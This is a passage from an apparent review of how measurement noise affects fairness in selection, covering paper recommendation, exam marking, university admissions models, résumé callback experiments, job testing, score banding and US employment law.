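The researchers had to decide how uncertain each estimate was. They reasoned that every paper had passed peer review, so someone at the conference must find it relevant, and that if a paper matched nobody well, its estimates were probably poor. They therefore added more noise to the estimates for such papers. A paper whose best match with any participant was 0.9 got noise with a spread of 0.1, and one whose best match was 0.3 got a spread of 0.4.

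Merit sampling roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every paper gets the same exposure, fell from 0.33 to 0.30. Here is how much participants used the system:

| Average per participant | Ranked by relevance (213 people) | Merit sampling (248 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Pages of recommendations viewed | 10.8 | 10.8 |
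| Abstracts read | 3.72 | 2.68 |
| Papers added to calendar | 1.44 | 0.85 |
| Full papers opened | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Bookmarks | 0.32 | 0.61 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Singh and colleagues conclude that fairness did not appear to harm users much. That reading is generous, because participants who got the lottery read 28 percent fewer abstracts and added 41 percent fewer papers to their calendars. Those differences could be due to chance, but the trial was too small to rule out a real effect of that size. It did test the lottery on real users, which the other experiments could not do.

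### A rule that tiny errors can overturn

Some selectors want a panel that represents many groups, where each group cares about who is chosen and not just how many of its own members are on it. One rule for this is leximax. Given how well each possible panel serves each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, leximax picks the panel whose worst-served group is served best. If several panels tie, it compares their second-worst-served groups, and so on.

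*Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection* (Henzinger, Peale and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two groups and two panels. The first panel has a value of 0 for one group and 1 for the other. The second has a value of 0.01 for both. Leximax picks the second panel because its worst-served group gets 0.01 rather than 0. If the second panel's value for the first group was overestimated by 0.01, the worst-served group gets 0 from either panel, and leximax should have picked the first panel, which is 100 times better for the other group.

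A natural repair is to tolerate small shortfalls. Henzinger and colleagues define a version that accepts a panel unless some alternative would improve one of its ranked values by more than a chosen tolerance without lowering a worse one. Even this can fail. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and there are three panels:

| Panel | Group 1, true value | Group 1, noisy value | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
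| First | 0.1000 | 0.1000 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.1005 | 0.0995 | 0.80 |
| Third | 0.1500 | 0.1500 | 0.20 |

With the true values, the rule rejects the first panel because the second is slightly better for group 1 and far better for group 2. An error of 0.001, a fiftieth of the tolerance, makes the second panel look slightly worse than the first for group 1. The rule then accepts the first panel, although it gives group 2 only a quarter of what the second would.

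Leximax, unlike a quota on head counts, uses estimated values at every step, and a tiny difference at an early step can outweigh any later difference. Henzinger and colleagues found a stricter version whose guarantee still holds under noise, but sometimes no panel satisfies it. Another version ignores all differences smaller than the tolerance and always has a solution, but noise makes its threshold imprecise. If every value may be wrong by up to 0.01, a tolerance of 0.05 can act like anything from 0.03 to 0.07.

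## Evidence from university admissions

The simulations on Indian exam marks used artificial errors. Exam boards and test makers measure some real errors by having two examiners mark the same answer or by estimating how much a score would change on a second test. Universities can also compare admission scores with students' later grades, though only for the students they admitted.

### How much error exam scores contain

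England's exam boards check examiners' marking by secretly including answers that senior examiners have already marked. *Marking consistency metrics* (Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, 2018), a report for the exam regulator Ofqual, used about 16 million of these checks from the summer 2017 school exams to estimate how likely a student was to get the grade that the senior examiners' marks would have given. The probability ranged from 0.96 for a mathematics qualification to 0.52 for one in English language and literature. In every subject, at least 95 percent of students would get that grade or the one next to it. The probability is lowest for students close to a grade boundary, which is a problem if a university's offer depends on that boundary.

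HEPI's *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* treats the senior examiner's mark as the right one, which is too strong for essay subjects, where two examiners can reasonably give different marks. But its figures leave out other sources of noise, such as a student's luck with the questions, so they may understate the total error. According to Tes' *How many exam grades contain marking errors?*, reviewers found errors in 38.8 percent of the 513,045 exam components they checked after summer 2025. The components were not a random sample, and many of the errors would have been too small to change a grade.

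None of these figures compares students by background, so they can't show whether one group's grades are noisier. They do suggest that a group that takes more essay subjects will have noisier grades, even when examiners treat everyone alike.

The American SAT is more consistent because it has almost no essays to mark. College Board's *Digital SAT Suite of Assessments Technical Manual* (2024) reports simulations in which the typical error was about 19 points in reading and writing and 21 in mathematics, each on a scale from 200 to 800. When the same simulated students took two versions of the test, 6.5 percent met a fixed benchmark in reading and writing on one version but not the other, as did 7.5 percent in mathematics.

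If the errors in the two sections are independent, the total score has a standard error of about 28 points, and the difference between two applicants' totals has a standard error of about 40. Two totals must therefore be almost 80 points apart for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Suppose 2,000 applicants compete for 200 places, and their totals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 150 points. About 130 of the admitted applicants and 250 of the rejected ones are too close to the cutoff to distinguish from an applicant exactly on it. Although the totals have a reliability of 0.96, about 38 of the 200 admitted applicants would lose their places if everyone took the test again.

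That reliability describes how well one SAT score predicts another. Universities care more about how well the score predicts performance after admission, and those predictions have much larger errors.

Teachers' estimates from 2020 are harder to check because the UK cancelled that year's exams. Schools submitted the grades they thought their students would have achieved, and regulators also calculated grades with a statistical model. Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* examines which students had calculated grades at least three grades lower, in total, than their schools' estimates. Without exam results, these gaps can't show whether the estimates or the calculated grades were more accurate for richer or poorer students.

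### When dropping a test helps

A university that stops requiring a test loses information, but it can consider applicants who could not take it. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (Garg, Li and Monachou, 2026) models this choice for a selective university that uses expected-quality ranking. In the model, two groups have the same distribution of true quality. The university knows each group's bias and corrects for it, but school records and recommendations are noisier for the disadvantaged group, and fewer of its members can take the test.

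Several independent measures of the same person combine simply. Each one contributes a precision of 1/σ², where σ is the spread of its noise, and the precisions add up to a total P. The reliability of all the measures together is

reliability = P / (1/η² + P)

where η is again the spread of true quality. In one of the paper's illustrations, η is 1 and the test has a noise variance of 1 for everyone. School records have a noise variance of 1 for advantaged applicants and 5 for disadvantaged ones. The groups are the same size, and the university takes 20 percent of the population. The formulas give these results:

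| Policy | Disadvantaged group's share | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Test required, everyone can take it | 47% | 1.09 |
| Test required, two-thirds of the disadvantaged group can take it | 38% | 1.02 |
| No test | 34% | 0.80 |

Without the test, reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.5 for the advantaged group, but from 0.55 to 0.17 for the disadvantaged group. The university can then hardly tell the disadvantaged applicants apart, so few of them have estimates high enough to get in.

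Garg and colleagues proved that there is always a break-even level of access to the test. Dropping the test raises the disadvantaged group's share if and only if the fraction of the group that can take it is below that level, which is about 56 percent in this example. The break-even level for average quality is much lower here because the test is so informative. Dropping it would raise average quality only if almost nobody in the disadvantaged group could take it. Between the two levels, dropping the test raises the group's share but lowers average quality, and above 56 percent it lowers both.

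If everyone can take the test, dropping it always lowers the average quality of the students admitted from each group. It raises the disadvantaged group's share only if

R_adv / R_dis without the test < R_adv / R_dis with the test

where R_adv and R_dis are the reliabilities for the two groups. The ratio in the example rises from 1.2 to 3 without the test, so the share falls. A test can be noisier for disadvantaged applicants and still help them, if the alternatives are worse.

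Students may also decide whether a test is worth the cost. With one university, those with strong school records take it and the others don't, so the cost mainly excludes people who were unlikely to get in. With two universities, if only the preferred one requires a test, some middling students may skip it and accept a safe place at the other, while weaker students take it because they have no safe place to give up. The preferred university can then end up with the weaker intake.

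Each university's best policy also depends on its rival's. In one simulation with an expensive test, both universities dropped the test, although the preferred university would have admitted better students if both had kept it. The other university gained applicants by dropping it, and the preferred one would then have lost too many by keeping it. This could help explain why universities tend to change their testing policies in waves.

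### Testing the model on Texas students

Garg and colleagues fitted the model to data on students who enrolled at the University of Texas at Austin between 1992 and 1997. They used college grades after the first year as true quality, and divided students according to whether they came from richer or poorer high schools. They then estimated the noise in each measure, in grade points:

| Measure | Richer schools | Poorer schools |
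|---|---|---|
| High-school class rank | 2.00 | 2.65 |
| Test score | 3.30 | 3.11 |
| First-year college grades | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Class rank was a noisier measure of performance for students from poorer schools, while the test was slightly more accurate for them. This is fairly direct evidence of differential variance in admissions. All the noise levels are high. The simulation's results imply that true quality has a spread of about 0.75 grade points, in which case the test's reliability as a measure of college performance would be only about 0.05 in both groups. This probably understates the test's usefulness, because the university had already used test scores and class rank to choose these students, and someone admitted with a low test score probably had other strengths.

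In the simulation that followed, 10,000 applicants, half from richer schools and half from poorer ones, competed for 1,000 places. All applicants from richer schools could take the test, compared with 40 percent of those from poorer schools. This gap is close to the one in California, where students from the poorest two-fifths of families are 38 percent as likely to take the SAT as those from the richest two-fifths.

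| Other information, and who takes the test | Poorer schools' share, with and without test | Average college grade, with and without test |
|---|---|---|
| Class rank, random 40% | 23.7% and 35.7% | 3.38 and 3.33 |
| Class rank, students choose | 40.8% and 35.7% | 3.42 and 3.33 |
| First-year grades, random 40% | 29.4% and 52.4% | 3.66 and 3.74 |
| First-year grades, students choose | 52.5% and 52.4% | 3.76 and 3.74 |

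Dropping the test makes both outcomes worse if the university has only class rank to use instead and students choose sensibly whether to take the test, but it improves both if the university has good alternative information and access to the test is random. With class rank and random access, the formulas give a break-even level of about 75 percent for poorer schools' share.

The results depend most on who is missing from the applicant pool, which the data don't show. More than 99.9 percent of the students had test scores, so Garg and colleagues had to model a hypothetical barrier to testing. They also assume that students judge their chances well, which is optimistic. A University of California report they cite warns that students from underrepresented groups might not apply because of their scores, even when those scores are competitive.

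### What happened when universities dropped tests

There is evidence for both halves of the trade-off. Garg and colleagues cite Joshua Hyman (2016), who found that for every ten poor students with college-ready scores on the SAT or ACT, another five would have scored that well but took neither test. So two-thirds of the poor students who could reach that level took a test, the same share as in the illustration above. After the University of California, Berkeley stopped requiring the GRE, a test for graduate applicants, applications rose by 19 percent overall. Applications from underrepresented minorities rose by 42 percent for doctoral programmes and 82 percent for academic master's programmes. These figures count applications, not admissions, and the pandemic began during the period compared, so the increases may have other causes.

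A University of California task force reported in 2020 that test scores predicted college performance better for students from underrepresented groups. The university nevertheless stopped considering SAT and ACT scores, as part of a lawsuit settlement. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), by contrast, reinstated its test requirement in 2022, saying that scores helped it find disadvantaged students whose schools did not offer advanced courses. Both findings fit the Texas estimates, but they come from students the universities had already admitted, so they don't show how many good applicants a test requirement keeps away.

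Emilio Borghesan (2022) used a national survey of students that began in 2002 to estimate the combined effect of the better access and worse information that would result from banning the SAT. According to Garg and colleagues' summary, a ban would slightly increase the number of low-income students and barely affect underrepresented minorities. These small changes are consistent with the two effects roughly cancelling out. They also suggest that both sides of the public debate exaggerate how much testing policy can change group shares.

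Many American universities are test-optional, so applicants decide whether to submit a score. In the model, by contrast, the university either requires the test or ignores it. A test-optional university also has to guess why a score is missing, since the applicant may have done poorly or had no chance to take the test.

Some states avoid the trade-off by making the SAT or ACT compulsory in public schools, paying the fee and holding the test at more convenient times. This keeps the information from test scores and removes much of the barrier to taking the test. In the model, it is better than either alternative, but it doesn't remove differences in preparation. In one study that Garg and colleagues cite, 78 percent of high-income students used a test preparation service, compared with 8 percent of lower-income students.

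### From admission to hiring

A university may want applicants to have equal chances of admission and graduates to have equal chances of getting a job. *Downstream Effects of Affirmative Action* (Kannan, Roth and Ziani, 2018) models a college that admits students based on a noisy exam and then gives them noisy grades. An employer sees a graduate's grade and group, knows the college's admission rule, and hires anyone whose expected true quality is high enough.

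In the earlier example, true quality averages 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B, and the exam has noise of 1. Group-blind ranking looks fair because equally able applicants have the same chance of admission in either group. But because the exam is noisy, admitted students from group A have lower average true quality, 1.36 compared with 1.65 for group B. An employer who knows this will treat the same grade differently depending on the student's group.

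Suppose grades also have noise of 1, and the employer wants an expected true quality of at least 1.5. The college could use group-blind ranking or the equal-rate rule:

| College's rule | Grade needed to be hired, A and B | Chance of admission and hiring at true quality 2, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Group-blind ranking | 1.76 and 1.26 | 28% and 36% |
| Equal-rate rule | 1.96 and 1.10 | 30% and 31% |

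The equal-rate rule nearly equalises the two groups' final chances at this level of quality, but it makes the employer treat them more differently. The employer knows that group A faced a lower bar for admission and therefore demands better grades from its members.

Kannan and colleagues modeled a college with a noisy exam and informative grades, and employers with a range of standards. They proved that the college can't give equally able people from both groups the same chance of being admitted and then hired, unless it admits nobody. It also can't make group membership irrelevant to every employer. Both results assume that a higher exam score never lowers an applicant's chance of admission.

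To make group membership irrelevant, the college would need graduates from both groups to have the same distribution of true quality. Group B outnumbers group A by a ratio that grows with quality, so the college would have to make admission increasingly harder for group B, relative to group A, as quality rises. But with a cutoff on a noisy exam, anyone of very high quality is almost certain to get in, so the difference in admission chances between the groups disappears at the quality levels where it would have to be largest.

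With a perfectly accurate exam, the college could admit only people whose true quality met every employer's standard, and employers would then have no reason to consider a graduate's group or grades. With a noisy exam, the college can achieve something similar by setting one high cutoff and keeping grades secret, as several top business schools do. Every graduate is then likely enough to meet the standard to be worth hiring. However, the college admits few students, and employers cannot identify those admitted by mistake.

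These results are about exact equality, and the example shows that a college can sometimes get close to it. The results assume that college doesn't improve students, that exams and grades are unbiased, and that employers don't value diversity. If the exam were biased against group A, the group's admitted students would be better than their scores suggest, and a well-informed employer might prefer them.

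### Several universities ranking the same applicants

Most applicants apply to more than one university, and a second application helps more if the second university makes different scoring errors from the first. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022), in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets*, study what happens when one group's scores are more strongly correlated across universities than another's.

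Suppose two universities have 100 places each, and groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. Half of each group prefers each university. Both universities give the two groups the same distribution of scores, so neither group has an advantage in either ranking. But each member of group A gets the same score at both universities, while each member of group B gets two unrelated scores. All the places fill when each university sets its cutoff at the top 6.8 percent of scores. Group A gets 68 places, because anyone who misses the cutoff at one university also misses it at the other. Group B gets 132, because members who miss one cutoff may still meet the other.

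Both rankings would usually pass FA\*IR's test, since both groups appear in equal proportions at every level. The inequality appears only in the combined result. Castera and colleagues proved more generally that if two groups have the same distribution of scores at each university, the group whose scores are more strongly correlated between universities has more members left without a place. If that group also has better scores, the two effects work against each other and can cancel out.

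Correlation between universities' scores can also help more applicants get into their first choice. If the scores in the example were unrelated between universities for both groups, each group would get 100 places, but only 5.1 percent of applicants would get into their first choice. Making group A's scores identical at both universities raises this to 6.8 percent in both groups, because fewer people get into both universities and the cutoffs fall. If both groups' scores were identical across universities, each group would again get 100 places, and everyone admitted would get their first choice.

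If two universities make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between the scores they give an applicant equals the reliability of those scores. A group with noisier scores therefore has a lower correlation, so its applicants have a better chance at one university after being rejected by the other. If both universities rely on the same noisy test or algorithm, they share its errors and this advantage disappears. Test-optional policies can make the correlation differ between groups when one group submits test scores more often than another, because a shared test makes the universities' judgments more alike.

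The proof requires that cutoffs fall as correlation rises. Castera and colleagues showed that this always holds for two universities, and for more than two if they are similar enough in size and popularity. Their simulations gave similar results in other cases. But they did not measure correlations in a real admissions system, so the effect's size in practice is unknown. Measuring it would require several universities to pool their rankings, because no single university could see the problem in its own data. Separate quotas at each university would fix the group totals in the example if they covered the students who enrol.

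### Bonuses and quotas in Chile

Chilean universities rank applicants by a weighted average of school grades and national test scores. In *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection*, Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues (2020) studied a highly sought-after engineering degree there. They used the first-year grades of about 3,000 students admitted between 2010 and 2014 to predict the performance of about 3,500 applicants from 2017.

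The admissions formula gave school grades a weight of 30 percent and the mathematics test 45 percent. The weights that best predicted first-year performance were 48 percent for grades and 24 percent for mathematics. Starting from these predictive weights, Mathioudakis and colleagues tried to equalise selection rates by income, type of school and gender, either by changing the weights, adding bonus points for the disadvantaged group, or setting a quota.

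Bonuses and quotas could almost eliminate the differences in selection rates with little loss in predicted performance. Changing the weights worked less well for income and type of school. The best bonus was 30 points for applicants with below-median incomes, 35 for those from public schools and 9.4 for women. The top applicant had about 833 points and the last one admitted had between 722 and 733, so the income and school bonuses were each about a third of the range of admitted applicants' scores. When the policy covered all three characteristics at once, the bonuses fell to 16, 26 and 7 points because many applicants qualified for more than one.

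For every bonus, some quota selects exactly the same people. But a bonus based on one year's scores can miss its target the next year, as can a set of adjusted weights.

Replacing applicants near the cutoff plausibly changes expected performance very little, because scores were only a rough guide to first-year grades. Mathioudakis and colleagues point out that this uncertainty could justify either investing in better tests or relying less on scores and giving more places to disadvantaged applicants.

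The researchers used real performance data, but they did not observe what happened after a university adopted one of these policies. They had no grades for rejected applicants, so they had to assume that the pattern among admitted students continued below the cutoff. They also predicted performance from scores alone, without considering background. If students from public schools do better at university than private-school students with the same scores, the bonus lowers overall performance by less than estimated, and could even raise it. The loss is larger than estimated if they do worse. The researchers could not check this at all for income, because the university's records did not include it.

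## Evidence from hiring: résumé experiments, job tests and score banding

A university can check its admission scores against students' later grades, but researchers can rarely do the same for hiring, because few employers publish how they scored applicants or how well their hires did the job. Many researchers instead send employers made-up applications in which names and qualifications vary at random. If otherwise identical applicants get fewer replies under some names, the names must be the cause. Researchers can't tell from the replies alone whether employers were biased against those applicants or just worse at judging them.

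### Callbacks for new graduates

For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 American job advertisements in 2016 and 2017, before employers could screen résumés with language models. Each advertisement received four résumés from fictitious new college graduates, whose names, such as Jack Schwartz, Darius Jackson and Adriana Hernandez, suggested their sex and race or ethnicity. A computer program randomly chose the degree subject, internship, computer skills and other details.

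About 15 percent of the applications led to a callback, meaning an interview invitation or another sign of interest. Across all jobs, the callback rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for Black men than for white men, and 1.4 points lower for Black women than for white men. The gaps were much larger in management jobs (entry-level managerial and professional roles). Black men's callback rate in these jobs was 5.1 points, or 28 percent, below white men's, so a Black man had to send about seven applications to get as many callbacks as a white man got from five. Black women, white women and Hispanic men also had significantly lower rates than white men in management, by at least 3.3 points, but Hispanic women did not. In office and administrative jobs, the gap for Black men was 1.7 points.

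Braun and colleagues then used a federal database of occupations to group the jobs by the tasks they involve. Two of these job groups demanded a lot of analytical work but differed in how much of the work was routine. In the jobs with little routine work, white men had a callback rate of 8.6 percent and Black men's rate was 3.6 percentage points lower. In the jobs with more routine work, no group of applicants had a significant gap. The researchers argue that employers can screen for routine work with tests, certificates and other things they can verify, but have to judge leadership or creativity from the impression a résumé gives.

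### How noisy judgment could lower callbacks

In their model, true quality has the same distribution in both groups, and the employer gets two unbiased signals about each applicant. The objective signal, such as a certificate, is equally noisy for everyone. The subjective impression is noisier for minority applicants, perhaps because recruiters read their résumés less attentively or know less about their backgrounds. The employer gives the impression a weight of E and the objective signal a weight of 1 − E. The noise in the combined assessment then has a larger variance for minority applicants than for majority ones, by

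E² × B × (1/π − 1)

Here B is the variance of the noise in impressions of majority applicants. For minority applicants the variance is B/π, which is larger because π is between 0 and 1. An employer who discounts noisy assessments, as in expected-quality ranking, will call back fewer minority applicants when the standard for a callback is high.

For example, suppose true quality has a spread of 1, B = 1, π = 1/2, and the objective signal has a noise variance of 0.5. The employer calls back anyone whose expected quality is at least 1 above average.

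| Weight on the impression | Majority callback rate | Minority callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| 70% | 10.8% | 7.7% |

The callback gap in this model depends on the employer ignoring the noise when combining the two signals but allowing for it when judging the result. If the employer weighted each signal by its precision, the callback rates would be 12.4 and 11.8 percent, and the gap would almost disappear. An employer who gave the impression 70 percent of the weight and then applied the same raw cutoff to everyone would call back 14 percent of minority applicants and 10.8 percent of majority applicants.

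Braun and colleagues acknowledge that proper weighting would weaken or reverse their prediction. They defend the assumption with evidence that employers weigh information badly. In one study they cite, by Hoffman and others (2018), managers who overrode a job test's recommendations hired people who left sooner.

### Credentials that narrowed the gap

The randomly assigned credentials test the model better than the comparison between occupations does, because they change what an employer can verify about an applicant while the job stays the same. Braun and colleagues split the advertisements in half by how much subjective judgment the occupation's tasks seemed to require. White men had the same callback rate, 14.9 percent, in both halves.

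In jobs where screening could rely more on verifiable criteria, an internship in sales and client work narrowed the gap between white men and all other applicants by 4.1 points, and a combination of programming and data-analysis skills narrowed it by 3.7 points. In jobs that called for more judgment, neither credential noticeably changed the gap, and the data rule out a benefit of more than about three points.

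The total gap in the first half was only about two points, so the estimates, taken literally, imply that the credentials put the other applicants ahead of white men. This can't happen under the model, because better information can close a gap caused by noise but can't reverse it. Braun and colleagues attribute the apparent reversal to sampling error, which is plausible because the estimates are imprecise. After they corrected for testing six credentials, the difference between the two halves remained significant for the internship but not for the computer skills. Study abroad raised callbacks without narrowing the gap in either half. Braun and colleagues suggest that employers read it as a sign of family money instead of skill, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

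### Noise or bias?

Braun and colleagues inferred noise from the kinds of jobs where the gaps were large, because the experiment did not measure it. To measure it, researchers could ask several recruiters to judge the same résumés independently and check whether the recruiters disagreed more about minority applicants.

Bias could produce much the same pattern. Suppose the noise is the same for everyone, but recruiters subtract β from their impression of every minority applicant. The combined assessment is then too low by E × β, which also grows with the weight on the impression. A recruiter who wrongly believes that minority graduates have weaker skills might also change their mind when a résumé lists a relevant internship. Braun and colleagues say they do not try to separate these explanations.

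Callback rates in the four main occupation groups ranged from 5 to 25 percent, which is too low to help separate the two explanations. Noise should hurt a group when employers call back few applicants and help it when they call back most, so at these rates both explanations predict a disadvantage.

Customers' prejudices, or employers' guesses about them, could also explain the link between tasks and callback gaps, which was strongest in jobs with a lot of contact with customers and coworkers. Job quality seems a less likely cause. Jobs that call for more judgment also tend to pay better, but the link became slightly stronger when the researchers controlled for pay and education.

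The comparison between occupations is also statistically weaker than the number of applications suggests. The sample covers 175 occupations, but a few large ones dominate, so it contains about as much information as 11 equally important ones. A test that allows for this gives a p-value of 0.15 for the overall link between tasks and gaps, or 0.036 after adjusting for pay, education and training requirements. In another experiment, with 108 large employers, Kline and others (2022) found no clear link between racial gaps and tasks when comparing jobs within the same company. The best-supported conclusion is that gaps are smaller where employers can verify more. It is still unclear whether this is because verification reduces noise or because it limits bias.

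### A job test at a retail chain

A standardised test might help if subjective judgment is the problem, but minority applicants often score lower on such tests, so many people expect an employer who adopts one to hire fewer of them. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a job test over a year. Because the stores did not all switch at once, the researchers could compare stores that had the test with stores that didn't yet.

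Mean and median tenure rose by 10 percent or more among people hired with the test. Minority applicants scored lower, but the test had no measurable effect on the minority share of hires. The working-paper version, *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, adds that the gains were similarly large for minority and other workers.

Theory alone could not have predicted this, because the effect of better information depends on how the employer uses it. Suppose two groups are the same size, group A's true quality averages 0.5 lower, and one applicant in ten gets a job. If a test raises the reliability of the employer's information from 0.3 to 0.6, group A's share of the jobs falls from 38 to 33 percent under group-blind ranking, because the scores reflect the difference in averages more closely. Under expected-quality ranking, its share rises from 15 to 24 percent, because the employer relies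 less on the group average and more on information about the individual.

Autor and Scarborough think the most likely explanation is that the informal screen and the test were both unbiased. Managers' impressions would then have already reflected any average difference between groups that the test measured, so the test would have made judgments of individuals more precise without lowering managers' estimate of any group's average. This fits the results, but so would a test and an informal screen with the same bias, because comparing the two methods shows only whether one is more biased than the other.

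The study has an advantage over résumé experiments because it covers real hires and how long they stayed. Tenure matters a great deal to a shop that constantly has to replace people, but it is a limited measure of quality because someone can stay for years and do the job badly.

### Treating close scores as ties

A test score still contains noise, and an employer who ranks by it may reject someone over a single point. In 1991 the psychologists Wayne Cascio, James Outtz, Sheldon Zedeck and Irwin Goldstein proposed test-score banding, which treats scores as tied if the difference between them could easily be measurement error. The employer then chooses among the tied candidates on other grounds, such as experience. The usual formula is

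band width = C × SD × √2 × √(1 − reliability)

SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. Multiplying it by √(1 − reliability) gives the spread of the noise in one score, and the √2 accounts for noise in both of the scores being compared. C sets how large a difference must be to count as real, and 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level. With an SD of 10 and C at 1.96, the band is about 9 points wide if the reliability is 0.9 and about 15 if it is 0.7.

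The five candidates from the first section, competing for two places, show how the method works. Ada scores 90, Ben 78, Cleo 76, Dan 65 and Eve 50. If they belong to a larger pool with an SD of 10 and a reliability of 0.9, the first band runs from 90 down to about 81, so Ada is alone in it and gets a place. With a sliding band, the employer then starts a new band at the highest remaining score. It runs from 78 down to about 69, so Ben and Cleo are tied for the second place. With a fixed band, the employer must select everyone in one band before starting the next. If the reliability were 0.7, Ada would be tied with Ben and Cleo from the start and could lose her place.

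The employer's rule for breaking ties, not the formula, determines whether Ben or Cleo gets in. If the employer breaks the tie by score, Ben gets the place and the band has no effect. A coin toss gives Cleo the place half the time, and a preference for group A always gives it to Cleo.

The same is true in a large pool. Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 candidates each and compete for 200 places. Group A's scores average 50 and group B's average 55, with an SD of 10 in each group and a reliability of 0.9. The difference in averages is real. The employer uses fixed bands, starting from a top score of 87. The first two bands contain about 100 people, who all get in. The third contains about 327 people for the remaining 100 places.

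| How the employer chooses in the third band | Places, A and B | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| By score | 58 and 142 | 68.9 |
| By lot | 62 and 138 | 67.5 |
| Group A first, then by score | 126 and 74 | 67.5 |

A lottery within the band barely changes the group shares, but it lowers average quality as much as a strong preference for group A does. Using experience as the tie-breaker could even lower group A's share if its members tend to have less experience.

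In *Potential Effects of Banding as a Function of Test Reliability* (1994), Kevin Murphy found that when reliability is moderate to low, the band is likely to be wider than the test's standard deviation and to contain a large part of the applicant pool. By the formula, with C at 1.96, the band is wider than one standard deviation whenever reliability is below about 0.87. A less reliable test therefore gives an employer more freedom to choose on other grounds.

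With a very reliable test, the band may be narrower than the difference between the groups' averages. Murphy concluded that banding may then do little to reduce adverse impact, even if the employer favours the lower-scoring group as far as the bands allow. Suppose group A averages 50 and group B averages 60, the reliability is 0.95, and the top score is 92. Ranking by score gives group A 26 of the 200 places. The band is about 6 points wide, and always choosing group A first within it raises the number to only 43. Group A's selection rate is still little more than a quarter of group B's.

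### The dispute over banding

Cascio and his co-authors defend banding as a compromise between two goals employers often have. Employers still select mainly on test scores, but they can use other qualifications, or the diversity of the workforce, to choose between people whom the test can't reliably tell apart.

The best-known critic of banding, the psychologist Frank Schmidt, argued in 1991 that its logic contradicts itself. In the example with a band of about 9 points, 82 counts as equal to 90 but 81 does not, although nobody could distinguish 81 from 82. And if 90 equals 82 and 82 equals 74, then 90 should equal 74. An employer who applied the principle consistently would have to treat everyone as tied and choose at random.

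Defenders of banding reply that the comparison starts from the top score because the employer wants the best candidates, and that every selection method needs a cutoff. Sliding bands also reduce the problem, since the person with 81 becomes eligible once the person with 90 has been hired. This answers the charge of inconsistency fairly well, but it doesn't address Schmidt's second objection, that a difference too small to be statistically significant is still evidence. With a reliability of 0.9, a candidate who scores 8 points more than another member of the same group has a better than 95 percent chance of being truly better at whatever the test measures, yet banding treats the two as tied.

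Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (2000), in *A Clarifying Note on Differences Between … Banding Procedures*, argue that the traditional banding method accounts only for errors in the test and ignores how well the test predicts job performance. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with performance, the candidate with 8 more points has only about a 57 percent chance of being better at the job. Aguinis and colleagues would therefore base the bands on predicted performance when the data exist, which almost always makes them wider. They argue that narrow bands wrongly exclude people who would have done the job equally well.

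Supporters of the traditional method object that the wider bands depend on which performance measure the employer picks, such as supervisors' ratings or customer satisfaction, and on its reliability. Aguinis and colleagues reply that even an imperfect performance measure is closer than the test score to what the employer cares about.

Their proposal makes Schmidt's second objection more pressing. A 57 percent chance is weak evidence about one pair of candidates, but small advantages add up for an employer who hires hundreds of people. Schmidt seems right that banding lowers expected performance unless the tie-breaker also predicts performance. In the large example, the loss was 1.4 points on a scale with an SD of 10. An employer can reasonably accept that loss in return for something else it values, but it should defend that choice rather than claim that the candidates are equal.

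### Group-adjusted scores and the courts

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust employment test scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race norming", in which government employment services reported each applicant's percentile within their own racial group.

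The ban appears to rule out several of the earlier methods, at least for employment tests and these groups. The equal-rate rule normally needs a different cutoff for each group, while expected-quality ranking and corrections for bias both adjust scores by group. The law makes no exception for adjustments that would make scores more accurate. An employer can still improve the test, retest candidates or add other measures, as long as it does the same for everyone.

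Banding uses the same scores and the same band for all candidates, so courts have treated it more leniently:

- In *Bridgeport Guardians v. City of Bridgeport* (1991), a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring a Connecticut city to use bands when promoting police officers to sergeant, as a less discriminatory alternative to strict ranking.
- In *Officers for Justice v. Civil Service Commission* (1992), another appeals court approved bands for police promotions in San Francisco, with race as one of several factors within a band. The city was under a court-approved settlement of a discrimination case.
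- In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago* (2001), a third appeals court compared banding to replacing numerical marks with letter grades. It added that banding would be illegal if an employer adopted it to make Black candidates' scores look higher.

The Supreme Court addressed that last point in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven had outscored others on a promotion exam, and the city threw out the results because it feared a discrimination lawsuit. The Court ruled against the city and said that introducing bands after seeing the scores, to raise minority candidates' results, would have broken the 1991 ban. An employer who wants to use bands should therefore choose them before the test.

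Using race to break ties is now much riskier than the San Francisco ruling might suggest. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which argues that even neutral measures count as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, an employer that adopted score bands in advance to hire more minority candidates could be liable even if it broke ties by lot.

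### The four-fifths rule in 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, which the June opinion calls unconstitutional. Under these guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure has an adverse impact should have a validation study showing that the procedure is job-related. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that the guidelines require 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study, and that employers will be tempted to avoid this burden by balancing their numbers by race.

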